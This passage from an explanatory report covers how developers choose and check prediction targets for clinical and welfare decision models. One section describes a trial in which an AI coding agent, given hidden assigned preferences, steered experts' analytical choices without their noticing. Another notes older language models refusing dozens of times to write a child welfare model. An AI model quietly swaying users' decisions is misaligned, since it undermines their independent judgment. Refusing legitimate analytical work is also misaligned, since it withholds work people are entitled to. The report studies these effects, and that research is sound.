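In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) studied published tools whose targets did not fit their purpose. They found 10 papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that met their criteria, all on software that reads the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions. For each, they worked out from the stated clinical goal what the model should have predicted and compared this with what it did predict.

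Where the training target differed from the intended goal, the developers had chosen the target because they had the data for it. They justified continuing by citing other goals, and they described the model in loose terms that hid the problem. For example, a team might want to find patients with undiagnosed depression but have only diagnosis codes to train on. It could still publish a model for "detecting depression", although the model had learned to find patients whose doctors had already diagnosed them. Kernahan and colleagues judged the tools from the published papers, without full access to the data, and did not examine whether the mismatches caused any tool to fail in hospitals.

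Kernahan and colleagues' method could also help a team before it builds anything. The team would write down what it wants to predict and who or what should supply the labels, such as a specialist, a family doctor or a laboratory test. Kernahan and colleagues used these two specifications to define the ideal target. If the available data don't meet them, the team finds out before it spends time on the model.

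### Analysts who follow their AI agent

Many analysts now use AI agents to write and run code. The usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), is that the expert still decides what to measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Participants used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

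In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each participant made four analytical decisions, each with two reasonable options. They chose the outcome (crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs), the method of comparison, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

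Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement was highest, at 92%, for the outcome measure, the decision most like choosing a training target. Having an opinion beforehand protected participants only partly. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that participants who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% when it agreed with them.

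The agent's preference had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But the earlier decisions had already shaped the numbers behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

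When the participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer who asked these analysts why they had picked an outcome measure would therefore have heard good reasons but learned little about the agent's influence on the choice.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake here. The researchers had also made the agent's preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary use. The trial therefore doesn't show that experts would accept a plainly bad target. The danger is a bad target that looks reasonable, such as a recorded outcome that past decisions have altered. Language models often predict such outcomes unless the user warns them.

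In screening, too, skilled people may defer to software. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, though a sample of six is too small to be conclusive.

Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts who use language models specify the target themselves, in words and as a formula, along with the assumptions that connect it to the records. Analysts should then check which column the returned code predicts, which records it trains on and how it weights them, rather than rely on the language model's explanation. Zhang and Coston have not tested whether this advice improves practice. Given how many participants in Anthropic's trial changed their minds, a written target may be most useful as a record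 that a colleague can compare with the finished model.

### Scoring each model against every candidate target

If the records contain several possible targets for the same people, a developer can compare the targets without collecting new data. The developer trains one model for each target, using the same inputs and type of model, and uses each model to select the same number of people from a test set. The developer then totals each outcome among the people each model selected, overall and by group. Obermeyer and colleagues compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions this way.

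Suppose an emergency department can send 500 of every 10,000 patients straight to a senior doctor. Of those 10,000 patients, 2,000 will be admitted to hospital, 300 will receive urgent treatment such as emergency surgery, and 60 will die within a week. Sixty of the 300 who receive urgent treatment will need an interpreter. All figures in this example are invented.

| Model trained on | Admissions caught | Urgent treatments caught | Deaths caught | Urgent treatments caught, no interpreter | Urgent treatments caught, interpreter |
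|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 440 of 2,000 | 135 of 300 | 30 of 60 | 117 of 240 (49%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Urgent treatment | 380 of 2,000 | 180 of 300 | 36 of 60 | 147 of 240 (61%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Death | 300 of 2,000 | 120 of 300 | 32 of 60 | 96 of 240 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

Urgent treatment looks like the best target. The model trained on it catches 60 fewer admissions than the model trained on admissions, but 45 more urgent treatments. It even catches slightly more deaths than the model trained on deaths, possibly because deaths are too rare for a model to learn much from them. The admission model also does badly for people who needed an interpreter, perhaps because doctors admit them less often than equally ill patients who didn't need one.

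Each percentage for the 60 people with an interpreter has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, so a smaller gap between models could be chance. A model also tends to do well on targets similar to the one it was trained on. If the developer added length of stay and total cost to the table, the admission model would probably do well on both, because all three measure hospital use. Choosing the model that did best on most columns would then count hospital use three times.

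The comparison also can't reveal an error that all the records share. If doctors failed to notice that some patients with an interpreter needed urgent treatment, the true number is higher than 60, and every model in the table may be missing those patients too.

### Measuring the true outcome in a random sample

If a fault affects all the records, the developer can get around it by measuring the true outcome directly, at least for a random sample of people. The developer pays for this expensive measurement and compares the results with the proxy.

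Suppose a health system covers 100,000 people, and its records mark 8% of them as needing extra care. Doctors examine a random 1,000. The records mark 82 of these people, but the doctors find that 112 need care: 62 of those marked and 50 others. Let Z be 1 for people the records mark and Y be 1 for people who need care. The corrected estimate for the whole population is

(average of Z for everyone) + (average of Y − Z in the sample) = 8% + 3% = 11%.

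This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines plentiful proxy data with a small sample of true outcomes. The estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 using the sample alone. The gain is small because the records differ from the doctors' findings for 7% of people. A more accurate proxy would make the estimate more precise with the same sample.

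To identify who needs care, the programme has to use the sample to check whether the proxy ranks people correctly and whether it misses more need in some groups than in others. Knowing that 11% of people need care is not enough, because adding three points to everyone's score would leave the order of the list unchanged. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would contribute only about 100 people to the sample, perhaps 11 of them in need of care, which is too few to learn much from.

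The health system could instead examine 500 people from the small group and 500 from everyone else. To estimate the overall figure, it would then give each person in the small group a weight of 0.2 and each of the others a weight of 1.8, so that the groups count in their true proportions. Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

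(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,640 ≈ 610.

The 1,000 examinations therefore estimate the overall figure about as precisely as a simple random sample of 610 would, but they include five times as many people from the small group as a simple random sample of 1,000 would.

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that Meta uses to check proxies. The software first checks whether the people with a measured outcome resemble the population. They won't if they come from a queue of flagged cases, for example. The software can reweight a moderately unrepresentative sample, but if the gap is too large it marks the check as unreliable. It then compares the proxy with the true outcome case by case, tests whether both lead to the same overall conclusion, and checks whether the relationship is stable across times and places.

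The type of failure determines what the developer can do about it. If the proxy is too high or too low by a constant amount, the developer only needs to subtract the average error. If its probabilities are wrong but its ranking is right, the developer can fit a curve that converts its scores into accurate risks. Fitting a separate curve for each group can also correct differential label error, provided the groups are known and the sample contains enough of each. But if the proxy ranks people badly, no adjustment to the finished scores will help, and the developer has to choose a different target or retrain the model. Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy makes the estimate less accurate, because the correction adds the sample's random error.

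Meta describes six uses of the software within the company. In four, it went on to use a proxy, in about 7,500 experiments a year, most of them about customer behaviour that takes a long time to observe. In the other two, every candidate failed, and one of these failures stopped the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. Meta is reporting on its own software, and a mistake about customers is less serious than a missed illness. The example is still useful because the checks sometimes led to rejection, and a check that every proxy passes would be worth little.

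A random sample is of limited use for rare or distant outcomes. For example, a sample of 1,000 people from English eye screening would probably include nobody newly certified as vision-impaired. People who refuse the examination may also differ from those who accept it. If past treatment has altered the outcome, measuring it more carefully won't show what would have happened without treatment.

### Testing for a forbidden target

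Sometimes a developer can't measure the true outcome at all but knows what the model should not predict. An admissions model should identify applicants who would do well on the course, not applicants of a particular race or gender. A test for depression should not mainly detect anxiety, which often occurs with depression and may need different treatment.

Coston's test, described earlier in connection with admissions, borrows its logic from the placebo in a drug trial. If patients improve as much on a dummy pill as on the drug, the improvement is no evidence that the drug works. In the same way, if a model predicts a forbidden quantity as well as a permitted one, its accuracy is no evidence that it measures the right thing. The developer starts with a finished model and a set of people for whom both quantities are known, then takes three steps:

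1. Recalibrate the model's scores separately for each quantity, so that a score becomes the best estimate of, say, the chance of good marks or the chance that the applicant is a woman. Otherwise, the forbidden quantity might look hard to predict only because the scores were never on the right scale for it.
2. Calculate the average prediction error, or loss, for each quantity.
3. Test whether the loss is larger for the forbidden quantity by more than chance would explain.

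The model passes only if

E[loss on the forbidden quantity] > E[loss on the permitted quantity].

If several quantities are permitted, such as marks and later employment, this has to hold for each one. The test counts the model as failing until the data show otherwise, so a small dataset tends to produce failures.

In a made-up example, half of the students get good marks and half are women. Among students with high scores, 70% get good marks and 60% are women. Among those with low scores, the figures are 30% and 40%. After recalibration, the average squared error is 0.21 for marks and 0.24 for gender, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% for everyone. If marks and gender are otherwise unrelated, the difference of 0.03 has a margin of error of about 0.04 with 100 students and 0.013 with 1,000. The same model would therefore fail with 100 students and pass with 1,000.

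A failure, like the one for race in Coston's admissions example, is therefore inconclusive. It should still prompt developers to ask whether they have chosen the right target and whether the task suits prediction at all, whereas after a failed fairness test they often add a constraint and keep the target.

Passing the test is also limited evidence that a target is valid, because the test only compares the two losses. The health-cost score would probably have passed a test of cost against race, since it was built to predict cost and did so well, yet it underestimated Black patients' needs. Coston uses a criminal justice example to show the method's limits and argues for combining it with other checks on validity. For example, a model could predict arrest much better than it predicts race and still be measuring where the police patrol. To discover that, someone would have to identify policing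 as a possible forbidden target and have data on it.

### Combining several targets

When no single record captures what a programme needs, the developer can combine several. Some data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed built one target from multiple outcomes to reflect more of their aims. Obermeyer and colleagues combined health with cost in one of their labels for the health-cost software.

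One method is to train a single model on all the targets together, so that it learns features useful for each of them. The developer minimises

λ₁ × error on target 1 + λ₂ × error on target 2 + …

The model still gives a separate prediction for each target. A larger λ gives errors on that target more weight during training, which can help when learning to predict a plentiful proxy also improves predictions of a scarce outcome. The developer can try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts the scarce outcome on held-out cases. The λs affect only training, not how much each outcome should count when the programme decides whom to refer.

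For that, the developer needs an index, such as

index = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + …,

where the Zs are the recorded outcomes and the ws are their weights. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

E[w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ | x] = w₁E[Z₁ | x] + w₂E[Z₂ | x].

A developer can predict each outcome separately and then combine the predictions into a weighted score. The programme can change the weights without retraining, and staff can see which outcome raised a person's score.

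The simplest composite counts a case as positive if any of the outcomes occurs, which weights the outcomes implicitly. In the invented emergency department, "admitted, urgently treated or dead within a week" would select almost the same patients as "admitted", because 2,000 patients are admitted and most of those with one of the other outcomes would be among them, even though the composite sounds broader and more serious.

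The people who run the programme can set the weights according to their values. For example, they might decide that preventing a death is worth as much as preventing 50 admissions, and give death a weight of 50. This is the same kind of judgement as setting gains for different grades of disease, and people will disagree about it. The developer should try other plausible weights and see how many referrals change. If weights of 20 and 100 lead to nearly the same 500 patients being selected, the disagreement matters little.

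If the true outcome is available for a sample, the developer can instead estimate the weights by finding the combination of proxies that best predicts it. Social scientists call this combination a surrogate index. Darmon and colleagues note that it is useful when no single proxy is strong enough. The estimated weights are reliable only if the sample includes enough true outcomes, and they can go out of date, for instance if a new treatment changes how often an early sign leads to serious illness.

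Without a sample or agreed values, developers may weight every outcome equally, but the result then depends heavily on the units. If costs typically vary by thousands of dollars and the number of chronic conditions varies by two or three, their sum will almost entirely reflect cost. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation fixes this but does not prevent double counting. An index of need made from equal parts cost, clinic visits, prescriptions and blood pressure would still give three-quarters of its weight to measures that depend on access to care. Averaging cancels independent errors, but these three measures would tend to be wrong about the same people.

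### When no target is good enough

Any of these methods can reject every candidate target. Some researchers argue that nobody should build the model in that case. Zhang and Coston cite Wang and colleagues, who argue that developers bear the burden of justifying systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. They also cite Raji and colleagues on how often people assume that AI systems work at all. In Zhang and Coston's own study, the older language models refused 44 times to write the child welfare model, and 43 of those refusals came from a single OpenAI model.

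The argument is most persuasive when the true outcome can't be measured even in a sample. Benefit fraud is an example, because an agency may never establish whether a claimant meant to deceive. If the agency suspends payments based on a fraud score, it can't show that the score identifies fraud, and neither it nor the claimant can find out how often the score is wrong, even if the agency collects more claims.

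Defenders of prediction can reply that human screeners use proxies too. A fraud investigator can't see intent either, and may judge by a nervous manner or an unusual surname. Doctors' referrals depend partly on their own attitudes to missed cancers, and doctors corrected little of the bias in the health-cost score. An agency that abandons its model must still sort the cases, possibly by a rule that nobody has written down or tested.

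This reply shows that the lack of a perfect target isn't enough reason to reject a model, since it would rule out human screening as well. But it doesn't show that the model is an improvement. An investigator can ask the claimant a question, notice something the records omit and explain the decision to an appeal panel. Investigators also differ, so a claimant whom one misjudges may fare better with another, while a model repeats the same error in every similar case. Those differences are also unfair, though, and a model's consistent errors are easier to find if someone looks for them.

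If the agency can sample the true outcome, it can settle much of this by testing the model and the human screeners on the same sample. If it can't, it can change the decision to depend on something measurable. For example, it could predict errors in claims and use the score to offer help with the form or to correct a payment. Accusations of fraud would then be left to investigations that gather evidence about the individual. The agency could also check claims at random, which needs no target and would provide unbiased records of errors for any later model.
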